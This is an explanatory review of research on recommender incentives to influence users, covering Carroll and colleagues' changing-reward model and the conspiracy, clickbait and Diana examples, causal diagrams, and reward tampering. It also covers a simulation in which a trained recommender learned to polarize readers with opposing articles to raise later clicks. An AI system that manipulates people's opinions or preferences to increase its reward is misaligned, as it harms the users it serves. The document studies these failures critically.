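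The best recommendation depends on what the user would otherwise do. The most enriching option is not always best, because the user may ignore it. One of the three researchers once kept a Netflix DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months and returned it unwatched. For someone who would otherwise gamble online, an entertaining science program can do more good than a serious lecture they would ignore. But the dull lecture may be better for a student who should be studying for an exam, because the student will close the app and go back to work, even though a retention metric would record this as a failure.

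Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy in their model maximizes the user's expected enrichment in the current round, including enrichment from outside activities, without looking further ahead. This is partly because the model leaves out any effect of viewing on later tastes, but it shows that a myopic system can serve people well if its reward measures the right thing. Much of the expected benefit of a longer horizon comes from correcting for a poor measure of value.

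The evidence that the method works comes from simulations. In one, the researchers used real film ratings from MovieLens, but had to simulate the recommendations and choices, and assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone. Under that assumption, their method produced more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks. A platform would also need to ask people how worthwhile their other activities are. Predictions could replace such surveys only roughly, since one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones.

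Choices alone may reveal a person's deliberate ranking of options if the platform varies the options it offers. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows that when both systems of thinking are active, choices between two options cannot reveal this ranking unless they are compared with other data, such as choices among three options. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which is to insert a pause in the feed. If many people leave as soon as they reach it, they were probably staying on impulse.

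### When a return is good evidence

A return is good evidence of value if the user visited deliberately, remembered any past regret, and had an alternative, and if past use did not itself cause the return. The example with W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8 shows what goes wrong when each condition fails.

Many visits begin without much deliberation, as when a person taps a notification or comes across a video embedded in a friend's message. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that embedded media puts a platform's content in front of people before they can use system 2 to decide against it. If every visit began like this, the user would no longer quit when p passed 0.833. At p = 0.9 the visits would continue, averaging 14 videos, and each would leave the user worse off by 4. The number of visits would then have the same defect as their length, because impulse could raise both.

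Users also need an accurate idea of what a visit will be like, so they have to remember how earlier visits turned out, though they don't have to know p or q. Someone who remembers only half the time they wasted will keep visiting until the average visit reaches 15 videos, at a real loss of 5 each time. Their return shows that they expect a benefit. A longer measurement period helps if people eventually notice the pattern. This may have happened in Facebook's two-year comparison, in which users with more clickbait gradually became less active.

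The third condition concerns W, the alternative the user compares each visit with. If W falls from 1 to 0.5, the user tolerates visits of up to 20 videos instead of 10. The app is still better than the alternative, but only because the alternative is worse. This can happen when someone's friends have all moved to the same platform, so that leaving means losing touch with them. Nor does leaving show that a product lacked value, since people may leave a good product because they have found the job or learned the recipe they came for.

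Even when users have good alternatives, a return shows only that the product was better than those alternatives, and the company may have had something much better to offer. Suppose popular videos are worth 2 to everyone, niche videos are worth 6 to 30% of people and nothing to the rest, and the alternative is worth 1. If the platform shows everybody popular videos, everybody returns and the average value is 2. If it offers both kinds at first, learns which kind each person prefers, and then shows them that kind, everybody still returns and the average value rises to 3.2. Retention is the same in both cases, so a company that optimizes only retention has no reason to look for the better feed.

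Habit is the hardest case. Kleinberg and colleagues leave it out of their model, although they note that it may play a major role in overuse. In standard economic models of addiction, past consumption changes how people later feel, both when they consume more and when they abstain. Suppose that after a year of heavy use, an evening without the app has become restless and dull, and its value, measured per video, has fallen from 1 to 0.4. The user could deliberate fully, with perfect memory, and correctly decide that using the app tonight is better than staying away, even though they might have been better off never installing it.

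Waiting longer can correct the errors caused by clickbait or a poor memory, but it does not correct this one. People learn to distrust clickbait over time, whereas a habit grows with use, so habit may explain more of the late returns than the early ones. In the method of Agarwal and colleagues, a habit that fades slowly would raise the estimated utility of whatever content formed it, and the recommender would then show the user more of that content.

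## When does a longer horizon create an incentive to influence users, and when does it remove one?

Models of why people return often leave out habit and other changes in what users want. Shirali, for example, assumes that a user's interests stay fixed throughout a session. If a model doesn't allow users to change, the system in it can't have an incentive to change them.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model users whose wants can change and a system that can influence those changes. They find that lengthening the horizon can create an incentive to influence users, remove one, or do both at once for different kinds of influence. The effect depends on how much reward the system gets from an influenced user compared with an uninfluenced one, and when it gets that reward.

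### A user whose wants can change

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process keeps the states, S, and actions, A, of the ordinary kind. Carroll and colleagues make three changes:

- A new set of cognitive states, Θ, describes the person, while S describes the outside world. Each cognitive state θ covers whatever affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

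- The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), now covers the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world.
- A family of reward functions, R(s, a, s′; θ), replaces the single one, with a separate scoring rule for each cognitive state.

The same person can therefore score the same recommendation differently at different times, and the system's choices can affect which scoring rule the person uses next.

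In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts in his "natural" state. Showing him conspiracy theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. His scores for each action are as follows.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
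| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob would want it always to show him the material, even if he stopped being one. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call this normatively ambiguous.

Somebody therefore has to decide whose scores count. One option is the real-time reward objective, which scores each step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step. Over a horizon of H steps, the system maximizes the expected value of

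R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H; θ_{H−1}).

A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement approximately scores each outcome by the user's preferences at the time. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, and training adds up the clicks regardless of whether the user of a year ago would have approved. This description is approximate because it treats a click as the user's evaluation and assumes that the system's records reveal enough about the user's cognitive state.

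Over three steps, the choice of evaluator changes which policy looks better.

| Whose scores count | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob at every step | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob at every step | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | 30 | 100 |

### What counts as an incentive to influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing the system's policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states that a person would go through under the inaction policy. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution.

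An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under that objective influences the person. If at least one optimal policy lets the person change as they naturally would, the objective creates no such incentive.

This definition also covers side effects. If engineers rewarded a system only for choosing at random, and random content happened to change people's tastes, the change would not affect the system's reward, but Carroll and colleagues would still say that the objective creates an influence incentive. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a narrower definition, in which an incentive exists only if the system's action affects its reward at least partly by changing the person. Removing that incentive makes a system safe only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader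 definition partly because a simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' paper did not appear to meet this condition.

The comparison with inaction is hard to apply to a real feed. "Doing nothing" could mean a blank screen, a chronological list or the person never having installed the app, and each gives a different baseline. The definition also treats tiny and huge changes the same way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead measures how far a person's preferences move from where a reference policy would have taken them, and limits both the total movement and the movement in any one step. On this view, change is normal, and the concern is large or rapid change driven mainly by the system.

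### Three effects of a longer horizon

First, a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Teaching someone a difficult idea, for example, takes many steps. If a kind of influence takes N steps, a system trained in episodes shorter than N never completes it, so it cannot learn that the influence increases its reward. Shortening the horizon can remove such strategies, but it removes useful ones as well as harmful ones. A short horizon also protects users less when the system looks only a few steps ahead but keeps running, because small changes that each increase reward immediately could still add up.

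A longer horizon also gives influence more time to repay its cost. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory costs 100, because natural Bob is the one who scores it. Every later one earns 100. Over H steps,

always influence = −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

never influence = 10H.

| Horizon (steps) | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
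| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob earns more reward than leaving him alone when 90H is greater than 200, which first happens at a horizon of three steps. Delaying the influence lowers the total, since each step of delay earns 10 instead of 100. So at horizons of three steps or more, the best policy by real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keep him that way.

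Carroll and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps, but the same payoffs also give a threshold for the discount factor, γ. If the process continues forever, influence is worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), and leaving Bob alone is worth 10/(1 − γ). Influence is better when

−100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) > 10/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives −100 + 200γ > 10, or γ > 0.55. At γ = 0.5, influencing Bob is worth 0 and leaving him alone is worth 20. At γ = 0.75, the discount factor the Pinterest team used for its video feed, the values are 200 and 40. Bob's payoffs are invented, so they are not evidence of what that feed does to people, but the example shows that an incentive to influence users can appear at a discount factor well below 1.

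The third effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can make the delayed costs of influence visible. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. Take these payoffs, which are invented for illustration:

| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 8 | 10 |
| Disillusioned user | 4 | 1 |

Suppose clickbait makes the user disillusioned at the next step, and one piece of news restores their trust. A system with a horizon of one step compares 10 with 8 and shows a trusting user clickbait. With a horizon of two, it has four possible plans:

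- news, then clickbait: 8 + 10 = 18
- news, then news: 8 + 8 = 16
- clickbait, then news: 10 + 4 = 14
- clickbait, then clickbait: 10 + 1 = 11

The system now starts with news. Showing clickbait once gains 2 immediately and loses 4 at the next step, so with a discount factor of γ, it produces a net gain only if 2 is greater than 4γ. A discount factor above 0.5 removes the incentive to show clickbait.

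The best two-step plan still ends with clickbait, because the harm would come after the last step that counts. Carroll and colleagues distinguish two kinds of horizon. If training consists of separate episodes of length H, the system behaves well until the final step and then shows clickbait. If the system looks H steps ahead and makes a new plan after every step, it never reaches the final step of a plan, and with any H greater than 1 it keeps choosing news. A feed whose horizon ends when the user closes the app resembles the first kind, since it doesn't count disappointment that appears only at the next visit.

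Dissatisfaction can also build more slowly than it does with clickbait. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers users who become dissatisfied over a series of interactions and then engage less, for example by closing the session or uninstalling the app. There may be no single recommendation that caused this, so a system that scores each one separately can miss the problem.

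### Which influence survives a long horizon

Bob's case fits a more general pattern. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about settings with two reward functions, one for the person's original cognitive state and one for an influenced state. The person can enter the influenced state only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is irreversible. The settings are deterministic and have finitely many states and actions.

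The theorem compares two long-run averages, where a long-run average is the average real-time reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. The first is an average the system can get once the person is in the influenced state. The second is the best average it can get without ever influencing them. If the first exceeds the second by more than some positive amount ε, and the horizon is long enough, then every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person.

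The proof compares a bounded loss of reward with a gain that grows with the horizon. Suppose the system needs k steps to influence the person and gives up at most C in reward during those steps. Afterwards, its average reward per step exceeds that of any policy that leaves the person alone by more than ε. After h steps its lead is therefore at least roughly εh − C, which is positive once h is large enough. Because the setting is finite and deterministic, a fixed policy eventually repeats the same cycle of states, so these averages exist and the first k steps do not affect them.

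The theorem does not specify how long "sufficiently long" is, and the required horizon varies widely. Influencing Bob reduces the reward by 110 at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and increases it by 90 at each later one, so the system recovers its loss by the third step. If influenced Bob yielded a reward of only 11 per step instead of 100, the gain would be 1 per step, and influence would first produce a higher total reward at a horizon of 112 steps. That is nearly four months if each step is a daily visit, but perhaps an hour or two if each step is a short video.

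The theorem assumes undiscounted rewards, which matters most when the gain from influence is small. A discount factor caps the total value of all later gains. With a gain of 1 per step and γ at 0.75, that total is only 3, too little to offset a sacrifice of 110. Offsetting it would require γ above about 0.991. As engineers raise the discount factor towards 1, the system gains incentives for influence that works more slowly or yields less reward.

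Real users don't fit the theorem's assumptions neatly because they have many cognitive states, they respond unpredictably, and their tastes can drift back. Even Bob falls outside the theorem, since he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone. The calculation for Bob still works because the system gives up no reward to keep him influenced after the first step. If a system had to keep giving up reward to stop people drifting back, its incentive to influence them would depend on whether an influenced user still produced more reward on average after subtracting that loss.

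The theorem's condition does not depend on whether the change is good for the person. An app that gets a reluctant reader to enjoy long books could meet it, and so could one that creates a compulsion.

The main empirical question is therefore whether influenced users bring in more reward over the long run. Facebook's two-year comparison suggests that clickbait may often fail to increase long-run reward. However, a longer horizon would increase the incentive to create a habit that raises use for years.

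### Influence that pays only for a while

Some kinds of influence are optimal at medium horizons but not at short or long ones. To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues classify each kind of influence at a given horizon as impossible, possible but not optimal, or optimal. They then list the ways it can move between these categories as the horizon grows.

| What happens as the horizon grows | Description |
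|---|---|
| Possible, then optimal | Influence with an upfront cost and a lasting gain |
| Optimal, then not optimal | Influence with an immediate gain and a delayed cost, such as clickbait |
| Impossible, then possible, then optimal | Influence that takes several steps to bring about and has a lasting gain |
| Impossible, then possible, then optimal, then not optimal | Influence that takes time and investment, and whose benefit wears out |

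Bob's case belongs in the first row. The paper's list describes influence in this case as optimal at every horizon, but this conflicts with the main text and with the payoffs, which make influence suboptimal at horizons of one and two steps.

For the last row, Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which the system chooses at the start whether to influence a person and can't change course later. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. This could describe a feed that gets somebody excited about a fad, which takes effort to start and gradually becomes tiresome.

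| Horizon (steps) | Leave alone | Influence | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Leave alone |

The influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, becomes possible at two, and is optimal from six to fifteen. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, and lengthening it to 20 would remove it. An experiment that compared only horizons of 5 and 10 would suggest that longer horizons are dangerous, while one that compared only 10 and 20 would suggest that they are safer.

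As the horizon lengthens, the incentive to influence users can appear and disappear forever. Carroll and colleagues describe a contrived case in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number. They expect real cases to switch only a few times.

A real feed also offers many simultaneous opportunities to influence users, each with its own horizon thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that can use clickbait or encourage addiction. Clickbait is available at a horizon of one step and stops being worthwhile at longer ones, while a strategy that leads to addiction takes more steps to discover and may become worthwhile just as clickbait stops being so. They note that it is still an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning find such harmful long-term strategies.

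Sometimes no discount factor removes every incentive to influence users. Suppose the conspiracy and clickbait examples occur in the same feed and don't affect each other. Clickbait increases the total discounted reward when γ is below 0.5, and influencing Bob increases it when γ is above 0.55, so an engineer who knew this could choose 0.52 and avoid both. Now suppose users are slightly less disappointed by clickbait, so that news shown to a disillusioned user yields a reward of 5 instead of 4. Clickbait then lowers the next step's reward by 3, and it increases the total whenever γ is below about 0.67. Every discount factor now creates an incentive for at least one kind of influence, and those between 0.55 and 0.67 create an incentive for both. The engineer would have to choose which problem to accept or change the reward itself.

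### Why earlier researchers disagreed

Before this analysis, researchers had given conflicting advice about horizons. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hardest to predict. These changes to the users can improve only the system's future performance, so a learner that considers only the present step has no incentive to make them. Krueger and colleagues warn, however, that making a learner truly myopic is harder than it sounds.

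*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender that has an incentive to influence its user even though it makes only one decision. It chooses a series of posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect how much the user clicks. The paper uses a causal diagram to show that changing the user's opinions can be a means of getting clicks.

The two accounts are compatible because the benefit of influence arrives after the reward the learner is trying to maximize in Krueger and colleagues' account, and before it in Everitt and colleagues'. One step can be as short as someone's reaction to a headline, or as long as an evening in which they read a series of posts and gradually change their mind. Knowing that a system is myopic therefore reveals little about its incentives unless we also know how much can happen to the user before the reward arrives.

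A third view comes from a 2019 talk by M. Chen about reinforcement learning in YouTube's recommender, which Carroll and colleagues cite. The talk suggested that a longer horizon could remove some incentives to influence users, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. With a longer horizon, the recommender takes delayed losses into account. This doesn't conflict with the case for myopia, which concerns influence with delayed benefits.

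Each side was right about the kind of influence it had in mind, but neither view justifies a general rule such as "keep recommenders myopic" or "optimize for the long term".

### Why the mathematics cannot say which influence is bad

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge makes her energized, and she then rates nudges 100 and being left alone −100. If the horizon is three steps or longer, nudging her every time maximizes real-time reward.

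Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same payoffs and transitions as Bob, so the two cases are mathematically identical. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the feed that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Any rule that uses only the payoffs and transitions has to treat the two cases alike, so if it stops the feed from changing Bob, it also stops the trainer from getting Diana to exercise.

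One response is that the model leaves out the facts that matter, which are that Bob has acquired false beliefs and Diana hasn't. Carroll and colleagues are sympathetic to treating beliefs separately, and mention scoring every outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That might distinguish the two cases, but somebody would have to decide which beliefs are correct, and it wouldn't help with changes in taste or ambition. Not everyone is sure about Diana either, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone, in which case the nudges are paternalistic.

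Adding the missing judgments to the reward is also difficult. It requires specifying which preferences users ought to have, which Farquhar and colleagues call an "unenviable task." For example, people may have no defensible way to rank political views, and even if they did, it might be wrong to build that ranking into a recommender.

A defender of real-time reward could argue that perhaps the system should influence Bob, because if the scores are right, influenced Bob gains more than natural Bob loses. This assumes that we can add up a person's scores over time and compare them between different versions of that person. Carroll and colleagues point out that the versions would have reasons to exaggerate. If natural Bob changed his first score from −100 to −1,000, influence would not raise the total score at any horizon up to 12 steps. Influenced Bob could then raise his own score to 1,000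 a step and bring the threshold back down to three steps.

Real-time reward can also favor influence that every version of the person opposes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the person's original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both selves prefer inaction by the same margin, but the influenced self scores both options higher, so a system that maximizes real-time reward will try to create that self. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

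With a horizon of one step, the system would have left this person alone, because that earns a reward of 5 and influencing them earns 0. With a horizon of two or more steps, it influences them. If a recommender counts likes as reward, the higher scores might mean only that the person now clicks "like" more readily.

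## Can a recommender learn to manipulate users' opinions?

A recommender may never discover a kind of influence that its objective rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore used a causal diagram to find where recommenders that use reinforcement learning could have an incentive to change users' opinions, then trained a small recommender on simulated users to see whether it would learn to do so. It showed simulated left-wing users right-wing articles until they reacted against them, then showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. The paper calls this "user tampering", which means changing a user's opinions or preferences to increase long-term engagement.

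### Finding an incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. In Everitt and colleagues' version, squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for the quantities that its training maximizes, and circles for everything else, such as the user's opinions. An arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it makes that decision. Any other arrow means that one thing may directly affect another.

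In their recommender example, posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. To find out whether changing opinions is a means of getting clicks, we have to separate the two routes. Keep the posts that the best policy would show, but suppose the user held the opinions that some other posts, *d*, would have produced. The system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions if, for every optimal policy, there is some *d* for which

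E[clicks with the opinions produced by *d*] ≠ E[clicks].

Suppose political posts make users angry and apolitical posts leave them calm. Angry users click on 50% of political posts and calm users on 30%, while both click on 40% of apolitical posts. The best policy for getting clicks is to show political posts. If a user saw the same posts but stayed calm, the click rate would fall from 50% to 30%, so the policy gets some of its clicks by making users angry. If calm users also clicked on 50% of political posts, the posts would still make users angry, but only as a side effect, and there would be no instrumental control incentive.

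Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable in question, to the reward. An arrow means only that one thing *may* affect another, so a diagram can rule the incentive out but can't prove that it exists or is strong. The conclusion also depends on drawing the right diagram, which Carroll and colleagues point out is often ambiguous, for example because it is hard to separate a person's preferences from their beliefs.

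### The path through hidden opinions

In the simplest diagram of a recommender, a recommendation affects the next recorded state, which determines the reward. The recommender can earn reward only by finding posts that the user will click on. The diagram leaves out the difference between Alice and Bob, the two students who had identical records but different reasons for clicking. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for the user's opinions and interests, which the system never observes. These affect how the user responds to the next recommendation, and each recommendation may change them.

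The new arrows create a second route to reward:

recommendation → the user's later opinions → response to a later recommendation → later reward.

In this diagram, the route never reaches the reward for the current recommendation, so a system with a discount factor of 0 gains nothing from the route.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect users' hidden opinions, meaning that its recommendations can change those opinions and that the change would raise its expected reward. They say a recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences.

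The definition of exploitation is precise because it is based on a comparison between two policies rather than on motives. But it is easy to check only in a simulation, because a company can't train a recommender on users who are immune to influence. The definition also covers influence that most people would welcome. A recommender that avoided clickbait because clickbait made users cynical would meet it, since it would have shown the clickbait if users' preferences never changed.

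### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Researchers had already studied a problem that looks similar, in which a system interferes with the process that calculates its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an agent that moves around a grid and is supposed to collect diamonds but not rocks. Two squares on the grid control how many points each object earns. The agent gets the most points by stepping on these squares until both diamonds and rocks earn points, and then collecting everything.

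They suggest that a social media algorithm that alters users' moods to get more "likes" might be a real case of reward tampering, if its intended task is to provide useful content. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead class this as tampering with the environment, because a feed's reward function is a fixed rule that gives one point per click, regardless of who clicks or why. Changing the user makes clicks more frequent but doesn't change the rule.

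Whether manipulation counts as a failure of the reward function depends partly on what the modeler includes in that function. The earlier model of a man who becomes a conspiracy theorist included his state of mind, because it treated his own evaluation as the reward. The distinction still matters in practice, because repairing the reward function helps only if the fault lies there.

One fix is to make an agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. The agent on the grid would then gain nothing by changing the point values. The same fix would not change a recommender's behavior, because its current reward function already gives a full point for a click from a polarized user.

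Other repairs have the agent infer the reward function that its designers intended, or use the one that would have resulted if it had followed a safe policy. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, these repairs assume that the hidden quantity has no direct effect on what happens next, which is false for recommenders. On the grid, the designer's preference for diamonds doesn't change how rocks move. In a feed, the hidden quantity is the user's opinions, which help determine the next click, and that click enters the recorded state. Engineers could satisfy the assumption by leaving clicks out of the record, but the recommender would then have no information about which recommendations had worked.

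The most promising adaptation is to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made, as Everitt and colleagues proposed. But people also change for their own reasons. If someone becomes interested in politics unprompted, a system that relies on an old model of their tastes will keep showing them very little political content.

### Training a recommender on simulated readers

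In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
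| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Articles from the opposing side polarize left-wing and right-wing users. Each such article multiplies the user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor that averages above 1, until the probability reaches 0.75. Centrists don't react this way. The recommender gets one point for each click, and its discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97% as much as a click on the first.

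Polarizing users can increase total clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. A strong-left user who sees only left-wing articles will click on about 12 of the 30. If the recommender shows seven right-wing articles first, those seven together get 0.7 clicks on average, but the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises to 0.75. The other 23 articles then get 17.25 clicks on average, for a total of about 18.

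The gain depends on the horizon. The first right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click immediately and adds 0.04 of a click to each left-wing article that follows, so it increases total clicks only if at least eight more articles follow. In a 30-article session, the discount factor would also have to exceed about 0.89. At 0.75, the value in Pinterest's video experiment, polarizing this user would reduce the recommender's reward.

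Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the total future reward from each recommendation in each state and corrects them by trial and error. The state was how many articles from each source the user had seen and clicked on. The recommender was not given the user's type. They chose a table over a neural network because a network might settle on a harmless policy even if a manipulative one earned more reward. Tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, but the guarantee strictly requires the state to include everything relevant about the user, and the state in this experiment doesn't.

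They then ran 10,000 test episodes with each type of user. For the left-wing users, the recommender had learned a sequence with three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses gave it information about the user's type.
- In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, even though these users rarely clicked on them.
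- In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on.

The recommender treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right reversed. No sequence of articles could change centrists' click probabilities, so the recommender followed their initial preferences. Its policy therefore depended on which users it could influence. The same phases appeared with four types of user who were not in the training set, including an "extremely left" user who began with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing articles.

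The second phase is the best evidence of tampering. Polarization alone would not show tampering, since a feed can polarize people without planning. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a simple rule that shows people more of whatever they already favor, which pushes their opinions towards one extreme or the other. But the recommender Kasirzadeh and Evans trained gave up clicks in the second quarter of the episode, which makes sense only because it led to more clicks later.

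Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with two simpler ones. One chose articles at random throughout. The other, a rough version of a multi-armed bandit, chose at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with the source that had the highest click rate so far. The bandit earned about as much reward as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the polarizing policy even though a safer one was nearly as good.

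The bandit also caused some polarization, however. About three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.1, three are enough to raise a strong-left user's click probability from 0.40 to 0.53. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward the manipulation added. To measure that, the researchers could have trained a second recommender on users whose preferences never changed, as their definition of exploitation suggests, and then tested it on the original users.

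### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The obvious objection is that Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing response into the simulated users. They based that response on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization. They reply that they wanted to test whether a recommender would exploit such an effect if it existed, not to reproduce polarization in detail.

The simulated problem is small enough that tabular Q-learning should come close to the best policy, so the outcome depends mostly on the payoffs. If each right-wing article raised a strong-left user's click probability by less than about 2.6%, the best plan for that user would include no right-wing articles. The paper specifies only that the average effect is positive. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can discover this strategy without anyone describing it, but it doesn't show that real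 users respond strongly enough to make the strategy worthwhile.

Purely mathematical models have the same limitation. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models recommendation over an infinite horizon and proves that weighting engagement too heavily, relative to penalties for polarization, can make opinions grow more extreme without limit. The proof doesn't involve a learning algorithm, but it depends on the paper's assumptions about how recommendations change opinions.

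The simulated readers also always stay for all 30 articles, whereas a real left-wing reader who received seven right-wing articles in a row might close the app. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users can respond by clicking less over time. This prevents their opinions from drifting in the long run, although they eventually stop clicking altogether.

Scale is another obstacle. Even with three sources and 30 articles, there are about 1.9 million possible recorded states. A real platform may have millions of items, too many to store every value in a table, so it needs neural networks to estimate the values. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment is highly abstract, and suggest repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, longer episodes and users who also change for reasons other than the recommendations.

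Large platforms have enough data to detect small changes in clicks. By a standard calculation, a test with about 38,000 users in each group would usually detect a rise in click probability from 0.40 to 0.41. But a recommender would first have to try the right sequence of posts, out of an enormous number, and then connect it with clicks that might come weeks later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a recommender trained on live traffic that counted rewards over only 4 to 10 hours. Such a system might learn a sequence that increases clicks within an evening, but it would not be rewarded for an opinion change that took a month to produce more clicks.

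### Simulations with richer users

More recent simulations use language models to play the users, so researchers don't have to write a rule for how each message changes an opinion. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) gave each user a level of stubbornness and an opinion about remote work on an 11-point scale. Whenever a user received a post, a language model chose the user's new opinion.

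In tests of single messages, a post from the opposing side pushed recipients further towards their own side in a minority of cases (27% to 40%, depending on the model). Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed this reaction, but here it appeared without a rule requiring it. When moderately opposed users read a neutrally worded post, 53% moved towards the sender's view. Adding a dismissive sentence reduced this to 27%. If people respond similarly, a recommender would have to select hostile articles from the other side to polarize them.

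Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also simulated networks of 100 users. Without recommendations, the final variance of opinions was 0.64. Recommending posts or new connections raised it by 0.05 to 0.12, or by 0.04 to 0.08 when they compared the networks after the same number of exposures. The recommendations followed fixed rules based on similarity, so the experiment tests how simulated users respond to them but not whether a recommender would learn to polarize users.

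*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a platform policy that learns. It simulated up to 1,000 users with memories, who could follow and unfollow one another. However, the policy's goals were to encourage contact between people with different views and to limit misinformation, so there was no engagement reward for polarizing users.

A closer test would combine a learning recommender, an engagement reward and users whose opinions can change. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated users who could leave the platform and whose political beliefs could move toward or away from the articles they saw. But Sparr deliberately designed the rewards to encourage manipulation, so the thesis is about what a platform could do on purpose. Sparr says it is not meant to prove that such manipulation happens now.

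*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders on engagement predicted by a user model and tests them over ten turns. The paper describes this model as a useful proxy for reward, not "an oracle for deterministic human behavior". The caution is justified because simulated users can have flaws that a recommender might learn to exploit. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that making language-model users more active led them to interact with items that didn't match their tastes, yet give higher satisfaction scores. A recommender trained on such users could appear to have changed their preferences when it had only exploited a flaw in the simulator.

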